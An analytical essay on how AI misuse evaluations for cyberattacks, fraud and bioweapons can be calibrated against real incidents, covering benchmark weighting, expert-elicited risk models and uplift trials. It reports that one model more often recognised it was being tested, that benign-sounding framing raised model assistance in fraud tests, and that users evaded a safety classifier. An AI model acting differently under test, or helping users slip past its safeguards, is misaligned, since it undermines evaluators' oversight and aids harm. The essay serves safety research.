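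The second set contains 13 simulations of complete attacks, covering all seven patterns in the framework. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. The sample is small, so a model that could solve a fifth of such challenges would still fail all 13 about 5% of the time. Even so, the contrast with the first set suggests that doing most parts of an attack separately is much easier than combining them. A model that succeeded at each step of a seven-step attack 90% of the time, independently of the other steps, would complete only 48% of attacks (0.9⁷).

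Google gives a model between 10 and 200 attempts at a challenge and counts it as solved if any attempt succeeds. A model with a 1% chance per attempt would solve a challenge about 10% of the time with 10 attempts, but 87% of the time with 200. An attacker who can practise in private might get that many tries, but inside a well-guarded network, the first failure could alert the defenders. To turn such a score into p, the share of real attempts that succeed, analysts would need field data on how often attackers can try again.

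Google writes that its updated framework is "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. This is a looser sense of calibration than comparing predictions with outcomes. In the same document, Google calls the estimates of harm in this area, which depend largely on case studies and expert judgment, highly uncertain because historical data are lacking.

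Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the model was better at hacking than Gemini 3 Pro but still below the critical level. The company also tested the model's Deep Think mode, which does more computation before answering. After accounting for the cost of that computation, the model did considerably worse with Deep Think than without it. A test that ignored the cost would be a poorer measure of whether the mode is useful to an attacker.

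Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers both tests of misuse and the monitoring of accounts after release, so Google has both kinds of data needed to compare test results with later misuse. Zvi notes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on the report, that Google could not rule out that the model had reached various thresholds. The model was also much more likely than its predecessors to recognise that it was being tested, though the effect on its results is unclear. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, tests that copy tasks from real misuse also need a realistic setting.

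### Fraud tests shaped by the police

Britain's AI Security Institute relied more on investigators' experience than on records of AI use when it designed its fraud tests. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) point out that incident reports rarely specify which model criminals used or how well existing defences worked. They held workshops with law-enforcement specialists and policy officials throughout the design. These experts reviewed a map of how fraud unfolds, helped choose the scenarios, made the questions more like those a real criminal would ask, and scored sample answers.

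The three scenarios were romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of chief executives to deceive their employees. The researchers chose them for their prevalence and impact, citing British figures that romance fraud costs victims £106 million a year, identity fraud makes up 59% of reported fraud cases, and the average loss from chief-executive fraud is over £10,000. These figures measure total losses, frequency and loss per case, which are all reasons to test for a crime but could rank crimes differently.

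Each scenario had versions for a criminal without technical skills, a criminal with them, and an organised group. The researchers asked the model 12 fixed questions in sequence, two for each of six stages from planning to expanding the operation. The questions openly stated a criminal purpose in half the conversations and gave an apparently innocent reason for requesting the same information in the rest. With variations in the models' settings and instructions, there were 20,088 test items.

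The team tested 14 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral, Meta and xAI. Two were small open-weight models whose safeguards developers had removed. Another model graded every answer from 1 to 6 on whether a criminal could act on it and, separately, on whether it provided more than a web search would.

On the first scale, 88.5% of answers scored 1 or 2, meaning the model refused or gave only generic information. On the second, 67.5% scored 1 or 2. Only 5.6% of answers contained ready-to-use material, but the share was 22.5% for the two altered models. Innocent-sounding questions raised scores by an average of 0.86 points on the first scale and 1.20 on the second. Larger and newer models did not consistently give more help.

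The AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, a summary of the study, concludes from these results that safety training determines the risk of misuse and capability does not. The test does not support a conclusion that strong, because refusals lower the scores and the researchers did not test a leading model without safeguards. The results therefore do not show how much more dangerous a capable model would become if somebody removed its safeguards.

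The summary also attributes the ready-to-use answers almost entirely to open-weight models with weak or missing safeguards. The two altered models cannot account for most of these answers, because they made up only 2 of about 30 combinations of model and settings. If every combination received the same questions, their 22.5% rate contributed about 1.5 percentage points to the overall 5.6%, or roughly a quarter. Other open-weight models may have produced some of the rest.

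More than half of the combinations used Claude models, because the researchers ran most of these models at several reasoning settings. The overall figure of 5.6% therefore depends on how many settings each model was run at, and fraudsters may prefer different models. If all fraudsters used the two altered models, 22.5% would be the more relevant figure.

Mai and colleagues tested only text, although much of the reported AI-related fraud involves fake images and video. They also relied on experts to judge what a web search would have found. Like Google's researchers, they used knowledge of real crime to design the test but did not compare the scores with later fraud.

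### How weights change the score

Once researchers have chosen the tasks, they have to decide how much each should count. An overall score is usually a weighted average:

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s is the model's success rate on one kind of task and w is that kind's weight, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose a benchmark has two kinds of task, preparing an attack and working inside a network after a break-in. Model C succeeds in 80% of the preparation tasks and 20% of the network tasks, and Model D succeeds in 60% and 50%, respectively. Suppose also that 90% of observed use concerns preparation, but analysts attribute 70% of the harm to work inside networks.

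| Basis for the weights | Preparation / network | Model C | Model D |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal | 50 / 50 | 50% | 55% |
| Observed use | 90 / 10 | 74% | 59% |
| Harm | 30 / 70 | 38% | 53% |

Model C looks more dangerous if the weights are based on observed use, and Model D looks more dangerous if they are based on harm. Weights based on use indicate how often a model would succeed at what attackers currently ask of it, which could help a provider predict what its monitors will see. Weights based on harm are better for predicting losses.

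Both kinds of weight are hard to determine. A task's share of observed use depends on whether the analyst counts attackers or observations, as with lateral movement in Anthropic's study. To weight tasks by harm, analysts have to divide the damage from one attack among its stages. There is no single correct division, because thieves could not steal data from a network without completing the earlier stages. Analysts could instead use the attackers' costs, as in Google's bottleneck study, or estimates from risk models that rely on expert judgment.

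Any weighted average also assumes that success at one task makes up for failure at another. An attacker who depended on AI for both kinds of task would need it to succeed at both. If the results were independent, Model C would succeed at both 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2) and Model D 30% (0.6 × 0.5). Simulations of complete attacks avoid this problem because the model has to complete every stage.

### How weights from use hide new abilities

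Weighting test tasks by observed use is partly circular, because people use AI models most for tasks the models already do well. If a model is bad at working inside networks, few attackers will use it for that, and the task will get a low weight. An improved model may then gain this important ability with little effect on its score.

Suppose a new version of Model C succeeds in 60% of network tasks instead of 20%, but does no better at preparation. With the 90/10 weights, its score rises only from 74% to 78%. If nobody had yet used AI for network tasks, their weight would be zero and the score would not change. Safeguards can have the same effect, because people take a task elsewhere when a model refuses it, and the task then looks unimportant in the provider's records.

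Updating the weights creates a different problem. Suppose attackers discover the new ability, and network tasks grow from 10% to 40% of observed use. The new model's score falls by 6 points, to 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 60% = 72%, although the model is the same and attackers are using its most dangerous ability more.

Economists face a similar problem when shoppers change what they buy, and they handle it by pricing the same basket in both periods. Test designers can likewise score both versions of a model with the same weights. The new version of Model C scores 4 points higher than the old one with the old weights (78% against 74%) and 16 points higher with the updated weights (72% against 56%). Publishing both comparisons would show how much the result depends on the weights, and publishing the success rate for each kind of task would let readers apply their own weights.

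Fixed questions can also become outdated. Mai and colleagues warn that their questions represent current criminal behaviour and may not suit future models or new kinds of fraud. The police can describe frauds they have investigated, but they have less evidence about frauds that only a future model would make practical.

### Tasks not yet seen in use

Test designers can respond to this objection by keeping a set of tasks for which nobody has yet observed criminals using AI and reporting the results separately, so that low weights cannot hide a sudden improvement. Rodriguez and colleagues partly address the objection by including expected future attacks as well as known ones in their basket. Google's 13 simulations serve a similar purpose for capability, since the company commissioned them before models had mastered the easier challenges.

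Past attacks by skilled people are one source of such tasks. If an expensive stage of a major attack required rare expertise, designers can test whether AI could do that work, even if no criminal has been caught using AI for it. They might also ask investigators which crimes are rare only because they take too much labour. Designers would have to use their judgment in choosing these tasks, and could easily include some that no attacker will ever want to do.

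The separate set could eventually provide data for calibration. Researchers would record when a model first solved each task and when investigators first found criminals using AI for it. For example, a model might solve ten tasks in January, and by December investigators might have found criminals using AI for four of them, after a median delay of eight months. Researchers could use these delays to estimate how much warning they are likely to have when a model next solves a task. However, eight months would underestimate the median delay for all ten tasks, because the other six have already taken longer.

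The dates would be imprecise, since the first known case may come long after the first real one. A task might also be missing from the records for the same reasons that can keep a count of attacks low, such as restricted access to the model, so its absence would not necessarily mean the test is wrong.

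## Risk models and harms with few observed cases

Even a test made of realistic tasks produces a score, not a number of victims or an amount of money. A risk model converts one into the other by estimating each factor that lies between them. For cyberattacks, the usual factors are:

expected harm = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

The model is again H = N × p × h, with the number of attempts (N) split into the number of attackers and how often each one tries. In an invented example, 50 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed (p), and each success costs the victim $200,000 (h), for a total of $4 million. Suppose experts judge that an AI system with a certain test score would raise each of the four factors by 20%. Expected harm would then slightly more than double, to about $8.3 million, because the increases multiply (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07),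 as do errors in the estimates.

### SaferAI's nine scenarios

In December 2025, researchers led by SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, applied this formula to nine typical cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). They defined each attack by its attacker, target and method. For the methods, they started from the seven patterns in Google DeepMind's framework and expanded them with help from security experts, because a pattern such as phishing is only one step of an attack. They favoured attacks that have been common in the past and dropped unrealistic combinations, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure.

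The nine scenarios were phishing by amateurs, data theft, the theft and resale of passwords, denial-of-service attacks, ransomware against small and large companies, sabotage of small and large infrastructure facilities, and espionage by a state. Murray and colleagues divided each attack into steps taken from ATT&CK, and included a step only if failing at it would ruin the attack. The overall chance of success is then:

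P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁)

Here s₁ means success at the first step, and each later probability assumes the attacker has completed the previous step. If AI raises the chance of success at each step of a five-step attack from 80% to 90%, the overall chance rises from 33% to 59%. The formula treats every step as a complete success or a complete failure, so it leaves out attackers who steal only some of the data they wanted or who leave traces that cause trouble later.

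### Field data for the baseline, judgment for the effect of AI

The researchers first estimated a baseline, the harm to expect if attackers got no significant help from AI. They used published records and case studies, with figures from police forces, government agencies, security companies and the press, mostly from the previous two or three years. They argued that AI had contributed little in that period because the models were too weak. In May 2024, for example, GPT-4o could solve only 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from hacking competitions. A security expert reviewed each baseline.

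These records have the gaps described earlier, which made the chance of success especially hard to estimate. Sources sometimes gave widely different values for the same statistic.

Murray and colleagues write that no verifiable data connect a benchmark score to a change in any of the factors, so they asked experts to estimate the effect of AI. They used Cybench and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software flaws for a model to find, exploit or fix. They ranked each benchmark's tasks by difficulty and chose five from each. The experts imagined an AI system that could solve every task up to a given one in the ranking, and estimated what each factor would be if attackers had that system.

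Collecting the expert estimates took a lot of work. The scenario of ransomware against small companies had ten factors, so each expert made 50 estimates. For each one, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. The nine made their estimates, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about chances of success, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks became harder.

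For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five different security experts, and one human expert checked for implausible answers. Human and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimate of the increase in total harm was much larger, in places more than ten times as large. Eight of the nine results therefore rely on simulated experts, who estimated a far smaller increase in harm than people did in the only available comparison, and nobody knows which group was closer to the truth.

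The researchers combined the estimates using Monte Carlo simulation. Software repeatedly draws a value for each factor from the range an expert gave, multiplies the values and records the result. The spread of the results reflects how uncertain the experts are, but it does not account for the possibility that they all share the same mistake.

### What the simulations found

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm was higher with the best AI systems of late 2025 than in the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could then solve 55% of the tasks in Cybench, and the leading system on BountyBench could solve 12.5% of the tasks there. Expected harm generally rose further when the researchers assumed an AI system that could solve every task in both benchmarks. No single factor explained the increases, though the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

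Phishing by amateurs had the largest increase with the 2025 systems. The simulated experts attributed this to AI's ability to write personalised emails and research their recipients. Much the same reasoning had led people to expect a surge in phishing after ChatGPT. A language model trained on the published discussion of AI risk may simply repeat the assumptions in that discussion.

Expected harm fell in the espionage scenario and in that of ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought that the AI tools of the time would sometimes mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall came from the way they expressed uncertainty. For quantities such as damage, the researchers fitted a distribution whose mean is:

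mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

where a is the lowest possible value, m the most likely and b the highest. Suppose the baseline damage from an attack is most likely $10 million but could be anything from zero to $100 million. The mean is about $23 million. A simulated expert then judges that AI would raise the most likely damage to $12 million, but gives a range of only $5 million to $25 million. The mean falls to $13 million, although the expert thought that AI would help the attacker. (These figures are invented.)

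Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They present the results as illustrations that other experts can criticise and improve, and consider them more useful for comparisons, such as judging which attacks defenders should deal with first.

The models' results are also hard to check against crime figures, because the models assume that every attacker in a scenario makes full use of AI, that safeguards stop nobody, and that defenders do not adapt. A recorded increase smaller than predicted would therefore not prove a model wrong.

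### Two related methods

SaferAI had tried the approach earlier in 2025 on a single step of an attack, in which a criminal group that has already got into a large company creates and uses malware. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) told security experts that the group would succeed 25% of the time without AI. This baseline came from professional forecasters, not incident records. The experts raised it to 30–35% for the models then available, and to 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest Cybench tasks. Seven experts gave estimates for every task, with about 15 minutes for each, and the researchers discarded the answers of two who had misread the question.

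Another group proposed a different kind of model in January 2026. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, compares it with SaferAI's. Both use Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a probability for every combination of its causes. SaferAI's networks follow one attack from start to finish. The January proposal focuses on whether a threat has become serious enough to justify a response, such as pausing a model's release, and it includes defences among the causes. This requires many more probabilities. An effect with ten causes, each either present or absent, needs 1,024 (2¹⁰), and field data could supply only a few of them. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, so they cannot easily represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

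### Correcting a model with observed cases

Numerical predictions are easier to refute than predictions of "significant" harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage. If the annual damage figures show no change, analysts know to review the model.

Comparisons of predicted and confirmed incidents have to allow for undetected cases. In an invented example, a risk model predicts 30 incidents in a year and investigators confirm 6. If investigators detect 15% of incidents, the prediction implies 4.5 confirmed cases (30 × 0.15). Chance alone would produce 6 or more about 30% of the time, so the data fit the model. If they detect 60%, the prediction implies 18 confirmed cases. Chance would produce 6 or fewer only about once in a thousand years, so the prediction was almost certainly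 too high.

That last figure assumes that the incidents are independent. If the same few gangs cause them in batches of three, the 18 expected incidents make up 6 batches, and the 6 observed incidents make up 2. The chance of seeing so few rises to about 6%, so the low count is much weaker evidence against the model.

Analysts can also use the observed cases to revise the prediction instead of simply accepting or rejecting it. One standard method gives:

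revised prediction = (k + x) / (k/m + d)

Here m is the original prediction, x the number of confirmed cases, d the detection rate and k a measure of how much the analysts trusted the original prediction. A k of 4 means they expected a typical error of about half the prediction. With a detection rate of 60%, the revised prediction is 10 / (4/30 + 0.6), or about 14 incidents. With a detection rate of 15%, it is about 35. The same 6 cases therefore lower the original prediction of 30 sharply at the higher detection rate but raise it slightly at the lower one, so analysts who do not know the detection rate cannot tell whether to revise the prediction up or down.

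Analysts also cannot tell from a revised total which factor was wrong. The original estimate of 30 incidents might have assumed 100 attackers, each making 3 attempts with a 10% chance of success. A revised total of 14 could mean that there were only 47 attackers, that each made an average of 1.4 attempts, or that 4.7% of attempts succeeded. To choose between these explanations, analysts would need separate evidence on one of the factors, such as a provider's count of attempts.

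To calibrate a test, it is most important to separate the baseline from the effect of AI. Suppose a risk model estimated 30 incidents by multiplying a baseline of 20 by 1.5 for the effect of AI. A revised total of 14 fits a baseline of 14 with no effect from AI. It fits a baseline of 9.3 and a multiplier of 1.5 equally well, in which case the experts judged the test score correctly and only the crime records were wrong. Analysts could distinguish these cases with a count of incidents from before attackers had the AI model, or with a comparison group that did not get it.

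### When nobody has seen a case

For some harms the count is zero, which is still informative if analysts know how many attempts there were. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest success rate that is reasonably consistent with the data:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With no successes in 300 attempts, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 1%. If investigators would have detected only a fifth of successes, the bound rises to about 5%. These bounds don't rule out large expected losses when a success could do very large damage. If a success would cost $10 billion, the expected loss per attempt is $100 million at a 1% success rate and $500 million at 5%.

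The bound also applies only to attempts like those in the sample. If the 300 attempts came from people using weak models, the result is weak evidence of what will happen when skilled attackers use strong ones. If nobody knows how many people tried, the absence of successes places no limit on p, since there may have been no attempts.

Even with few or no observed cases, analysts can put an upper limit on an event's annual probability. Murray, Barrett and colleagues mention biological weapons as one area where a lack of recent attacks sets such a limit. Twenty years without a given kind of attack would rule out an annual probability above about 14%, if the risk had stayed the same and somebody would have noticed an attack. That limit is far too high to be of much use for an event that could kill millions of people.

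### From a laboratory trial to the risk of an epidemic

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built a risk model for one such event, an epidemic that a lone attacker or a very small group causes on purpose. Luca Righetti works at GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI governance. The model multiplies six factors:

- the number of people with a given education
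- the share of them who could make a virus
- the share whom nobody would catch or stop
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

Righetti then considers a hypothetical case in which a randomised trial found that AI enabled an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that AI could also help to plan an attack. Righetti estimates that, without new protective measures, the annual chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median rose from 0.1% to 0.6%.

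These figures are much less certain than they appear. Righetti's 90% range is 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI system and 0.15% to 13% with it, so the two ranges overlap. Some of the increase also comes from judgment rather than from the trial. For graduates, the trial result raises the share who could make a virus from about 1% to 11%. Righetti separately assumes that the share who would try doubles, from 0.03 to 0.06 per million people a year, a change that a laboratory trial cannot measure. Together, the two changes multiply that group's contribution to the risk by 22.

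Waiting for outcomes would hardly test the model. The chance of five years without such an epidemic is 95% if the annual risk is 1%, and 99% if it is 0.15%. Five years without one would therefore be almost equally likely whether or not AI had multiplied the risk by seven. At 1% a year, it would take about 300 years to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

### Biological research on Anthropic's models

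In its September report, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. The company knew of no private firm that had published such evidence before. Three cases involved viruses and two involved toxins. The scientists were outside the countries where Anthropic offers its models, and several had links to state research programmes.

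None of the cases is a confirmed attempt to make a weapon, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the company could not determine whether the research was legitimate, because the same work can lead to a vaccine or a more dangerous pathogen.

The cases are most informative about who uses AI for such research and what they want from it. The users were trained researchers who wanted help designing studies, analysing data and writing grant applications, whereas many tests of biological misuse measure whether AI could help a novice recreate a known weapon. In the two toxin cases, most of the requests passed Anthropic's safety classifier, which the company had designed mainly to keep novices from making known weapons. The scientists in those cases were working on new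 compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. A test that covered only novices and known weapons would therefore have missed much of the activity Anthropic found.

These cases provide much weaker evidence of uplift. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but used weak models because the classifier blocked the sensitive work on stronger ones. Anthropic judged that the weak models had given only limited, mostly clerical help. Another user had the much more capable Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour. Nobody knows how long either person would have taken without AI, or whether the research would have turned out differently. Anthropic based its judgment about the weak models partly on what it already knew of their abilities, so that judgment is not an independent check on tests of those abilities.

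The five cases can't be used to estimate a rate either, because Anthropic chose them as notable examples. The company also searched more broadly, through 30 days of activity associated with institutions in what it regards as adversarial states, and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could also have had harmful uses. This count doesn't give a rate without the number of institutions or users examined. The formula for zero successes also can't be applied to the 35 efforts to infer a success rate below 8%, because it requires attempts that are known to have failed. Most of these scientists were probably not attempting an attack, and the result of any harmful work is unknown.

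Anthropic concludes from the cases that state-linked groups doing research with possible military uses want its models and often evade its controls to get them. It does not treat the cases as evidence that Claude is about to enable a biological attack. In a risk model, the cases are evidence about the number of interested actors, but they do not help estimate those actors' chance of success or the damage they would do.

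### Trials as a substitute for field outcomes

With so few field cases, randomised trials are the closest available substitute for field data on one factor in the model, the chance that somebody with AI can do the work. Trials may also become more important for common crimes. Jackson and colleagues expect attacks without AI to become increasingly hard to find. Incident records would then lack a baseline, and researchers may have to create one by recruiting people to work without AI.

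In the 2026 laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 5.2% of novices with AI finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. The difference is −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval about −10 to +7). The 10-point increase that Righetti considered is outside this interval, which suggests that the AI models of mid-2025 had not reached that threshold. But Righetti's threshold concerns graduates in science and engineering, the trial's tasks only modelled the work of making a virus, and newer models may give more help.

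In the other 2026 trial, Zhang and colleagues found a fourfold gain on written and computational problems. An analyst might instead use that figure to estimate the increase in people who can make a virus. This would assume that laboratory skill improves as much as written answers do, and the laboratory trial is evidence against that assumption.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose common standards for such trials. They would measure uplift as a ratio:

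U = performance of people with AI / performance of people without AI

They also recommend testing the AI system alone, to find out whether people add anything beyond passing on its answers. For the laboratory trial, U is about 0.8, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.2 to 2.8. This result makes a fivefold increase very unlikely but is consistent with a doubling or more.

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that in this field, missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm. They want trials to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety (their example is a fivefold increase). If a doubling were enough to matter, a trial with the same baseline of 6.6% would need about 530 people in each group. They also argue that researchers shouldn't call a model safe just because a trial found no significant difference, but should show that the effect lies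 within limits set in advance.

When nobody in the group without AI succeeds, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat this as a sign that AI has made something newly possible. That may be right for a large trial, but in a small one an infinite ratio could be due to luck. If exactly one person out of 153 succeeds and AI makes no difference, there is about an even chance that this person is in the AI group.

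Trials are slow compared with the release of new models, so Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest using earlier trials to predict uplift from benchmark scores:

U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

Here B₁ to Bₙ are a model's scores on n benchmarks, and researchers estimate the weights β from models that have already been through a trial. This method calibrates against trial results instead of field outcomes, and like a surrogate index, it needs at least as many trials as weights. The two trials from 2026 could not provide the first data points, because their tasks differed so much that their ratios measure different things.

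Even a perfect series of trials with volunteers would not measure the other factors in the risk model, such as how many people want to cause an epidemic, how many of them the police would stop and how many people would die. Researchers must also use safe tasks in place of dangerous ones. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking whether performance on one safe task predicts performance on similar ones, and suggest requiring it to explain more than 25% of the variation. That threshold corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, well below the standard for a highly reliable surrogate in medicine. Researchers would still have to assume that performance on the safe task predicts performance on the dangerous one.

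### The dispute over validation

Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe did not agree on how much testing a risk model needs before anyone should rely on it. The normal way to validate a model is to compare its predictions with what happened, as insurers do when they check flood models against flood records. By that standard, nobody can show that a model of AI-assisted catastrophes is right without comparing it with outcomes. But the model is meant to help people prevent those catastrophes, so waiting for enough of them to test it would defeat its purpose.

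Those who want to use the models anyway can reply that decisions about releasing AI systems cannot be put off, and that the alternative is often a judgment whose assumptions are unstated. But a precise figure may look more trustworthy than the guesses behind it. Jackson and colleagues warn that without agreed standards, analysts may combine unrelated data and methods into models of doubtful value. The participants identified some partial ways to test a model, and there are others.

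Near misses, such as attacks that failed or that the police prevented, are more common than catastrophes. In Righetti's model, between a third and two-thirds of capable attackers would be caught or stopped, depending on their education, and a fifth of the remaining attacks would grow into an epidemic. That implies about 7 to 15 attempts for every epidemic. If the annual chance of an epidemic were 1%, or about one a century, there would be an attempt about every 7 to 13 years, which is still infrequent. A series of attempts would support the model's estimate of how many people try, but would not confirm how many attacks succeed, because the ratio of attempts to epidemics comes from the model itself.

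Near misses are also poorly documented. Governments may keep foiled plots secret, and companies have reasons not to admit that their systems were involved. Some workshop participants suggested that a neutral body collect reports, as NASA does for aviation safety because airlines were reluctant to share data with their regulator.

A second approach is to check one part of the model at a time. If each of four independent factors could be wrong by up to a factor of 3 in either direction, the overall estimate could be wrong by up to about a factor of 9 (3^√4). A trial that measured one factor perfectly would reduce this to about 6.7 (3^√3). This helps, but most of the uncertainty remains. Analysts can use the same kind of calculation to find which factor contributes most to the uncertainty, and study that one first.

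Other partial checks don't require data on outcomes. Analysts can vary each input to see whether the conclusion changes, or repeat the exercise with different experts to see whether the same factors matter most. Jackson and colleagues point out that such tests measure whether a model is stable and coherent, not whether it is accurate. A model would still pass if every expert made the same mistake about the number of attackers.

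Data on observed use is more directly useful for checking a risk model's assumptions. A model might assume, for example, that only skilled groups attempt a certain attack. Jackson and colleagues propose listing every assumption and the evidence for it, then watching incident reports and providers' usage logs for signs that one has become false. A single well-documented case of an amateur carrying out the attack would then be enough to prompt a review, though it could not establish how often amateurs do so.

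The third approach is to compare rare harms with related ones that are more common. Fraud and ransomware produce enough cases each year to test whether a group of experts tends to overestimate the effect of AI, and analysts could then adjust the same experts' estimates of rarer harms. Some evidence of this kind already exists. The experts and forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed predicted a success rate in the laboratory trial that was about five times the actual rate. This does not justify dividing every biological estimate by five, because the error came from one trial and a different group of experts might underestimate how many people would try to cause an epidemic.

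The comparison also fails if AI makes a new kind of attack possible. SaferAI's method multiplies a baseline by the effect of AI, so if nobody has ever attempted an attack, the baseline is zero and so is the estimate, however capable the model becomes. Analysts would have to estimate the number of attackers directly.

How accurate a model needs to be depends on the decision. Jackson and colleagues observe that two models may give different estimates of total damage but the same answer about which safeguard would reduce it most. As an invented example, suppose one model estimates annual damage at $10 million and another at $100 million, and in both, one safeguard would prevent 40% of the damage, twice as much as any alternative. A company that has already decided to buy one safeguard of a given price can choose without knowing which model is right. But if the safeguard costs $20 million a year,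 the company can't tell whether it is worth buying, because it would prevent $4 million of damage a year under the first model and $40 million under the second.
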